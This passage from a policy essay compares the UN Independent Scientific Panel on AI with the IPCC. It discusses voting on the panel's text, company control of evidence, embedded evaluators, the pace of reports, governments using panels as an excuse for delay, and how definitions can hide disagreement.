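In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* suggested a compromise for the UN panel, in which an advisory council could add footnotes recording dissent, change the wording by a two-thirds majority and approve the final text. Under that rule, no single state could have blocked a sentence, whereas one can in the IPCC.

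The General Assembly followed neither proposal and gave governments no vote on the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this arrangement, because a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute attention to AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. Bengio's separate report continues, which is part of what they wanted, so there are now two fast, independent assessments but no slow one that governments help to write.

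The IPCC's recent record makes that choice easier to defend. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time running to agree on when to publish its next reports, according to Carbon Brief. Pouget and colleagues themselves admitted that the IPCC had become more politicised and that later bodies on the same model had not gained the same influence. But these disputes also show that governments care what the IPCC publishes. An absence of disputes over the AI panel's text would not be a good sign if governments had lost interest in it.

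Other critics object that an official panel would exaggerate. An opinion piece published by KPNW, an American radio station, claims that the IPCC's summaries sensationalise the science and that doing the same with AI could devastate its development. The argument is weak because the documented changes to IPCC summaries mostly made the wording milder or vaguer.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

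Companies hold much of the evidence about AI. Norway could measure the acidity of its own rain whatever Britain disclosed, but outsiders need a company's permission to test a model it hasn't released. This seriously weakens a panel's ability to build agreement, because its members can review only what companies let them see. It also makes some public body more necessary, since a company's rivals and customers have little reason to take its word.

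In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that welcomed calls by AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them. The signatories said evaluators should keep full editorial control and must not accept payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access does not guarantee useful results. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about the science of testing and the evaluators' independence. Embedding evaluators would help a panel if they could publish, but their access currently depends on the companies' goodwill.

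The UN panel also works faster than the IPCC, which takes six or seven years over each assessment. After that long, most findings about a particular AI model would be useless. The UN panel reports every year and produced its brief on the Hugging Face breach within months. But according to Oweke, these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and Bengio noted in February that studies involving people take months to run. Working quickly therefore weakens a panel's authority on what the latest models can do. The need for speed also makes a standing panel more necessary, because a new group of experts would lose a year to recruitment and arguments about procedure.

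The most severe risks in AI forecasts involve systems that nobody has built. Bengio compares them to climate tipping points, which are uncertain because there is too little past evidence. Climate scientists can check their models against the past century's temperatures, but there is no record of machines that outperform people at everything. This limits how far any panel can create agreement on these risks. However, forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year can be checked within a year, while climate scientists have waited decades to check theirs. Experts could therefore agree on the pace of AI progress faster than they did on warming.

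In its brief on the Hugging Face breach, the UN panel sensibly separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

Experts also disagree about the danger itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument that the bombing of Hiroshima united people in a way that AI has not. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* asks which event people will later regard as AI's equivalent of the Villach climate conference and finds no clear answer. A treaty may not require as much unity as Hiroshima produced, because governments signed the acid rain treaty while experts still disagreed about the damage. Disagreement makes it harder for a panel to announce a consensus, but it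 also makes the panel more useful if it can find out why the experts disagree.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the February meeting that people often disagree about solutions because they don't share an understanding of the problem. For example, said Anne Bouverot, France's AI envoy, someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs may favour a universal basic income, while someone who expects it to change jobs will favour retraining. A panel could show them that they disagree about a forecast. It could not resolve that disagreement if they would still disagree after agreeing on how capable AI will become, as many of the economists whose forecasts the UN panel cited would.

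### Panels as an excuse for delay

A government that wants to do nothing about AI can say it is waiting for the UN scientific panel. The panel's members have warned that clear evidence may come too late, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Fudan University recommends neither waiting until problems are fully exposed nor acting hastily without common evidence. Nearly every government could accept this advice because it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

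One reply is that a panel doesn't stop anyone from acting. The White House finalised its testing framework a month after the panel's first report. A yearly report also gives governments less time to delay before the next one than the IPCC's longer cycle does. The American officials who supported the IPCC to buy time ended up with a report that made delay harder to defend. But these replies all assume that someone will hold the government to account when the report comes out. It would help if ministers said in advance which findings would lead them to act.

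### Disagreement presented as settled

According to the United Nations Foundation, diplomats and experts who met in February 2026 discussed two ways a panel can misstate what is known. It can claim too little, which leaves governments too uncertain to act, or too much, by offering false certainty or a narrow point of view. The participants recommended that panels state disagreements openly and explain the assumptions behind them.

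A definition can hide a disagreement. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticises the panel's definition of AI, which adapts earlier ones from the OECD and the European Union. Salvaggio argues that each revision since 2019 has moved the people who build AI further out of view, so a document meant to be neutral takes a political position and will influence other policies. Co-production predicts this kind of effect, since whoever defines a problem also influences who seems responsible for it. In the panel's defence, Salvaggio also quotes a sentence from its report that attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

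A panel can make dissent easier to see by publishing it. In a footnote to the 2024 interim version of Bengio's report, Ireland's representative noted a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". But one footnote doesn't show how many others agreed. Finding that out would take an annual survey of a large sample of AI researchers, with published figures for the share who reject each of the panel's main findings.
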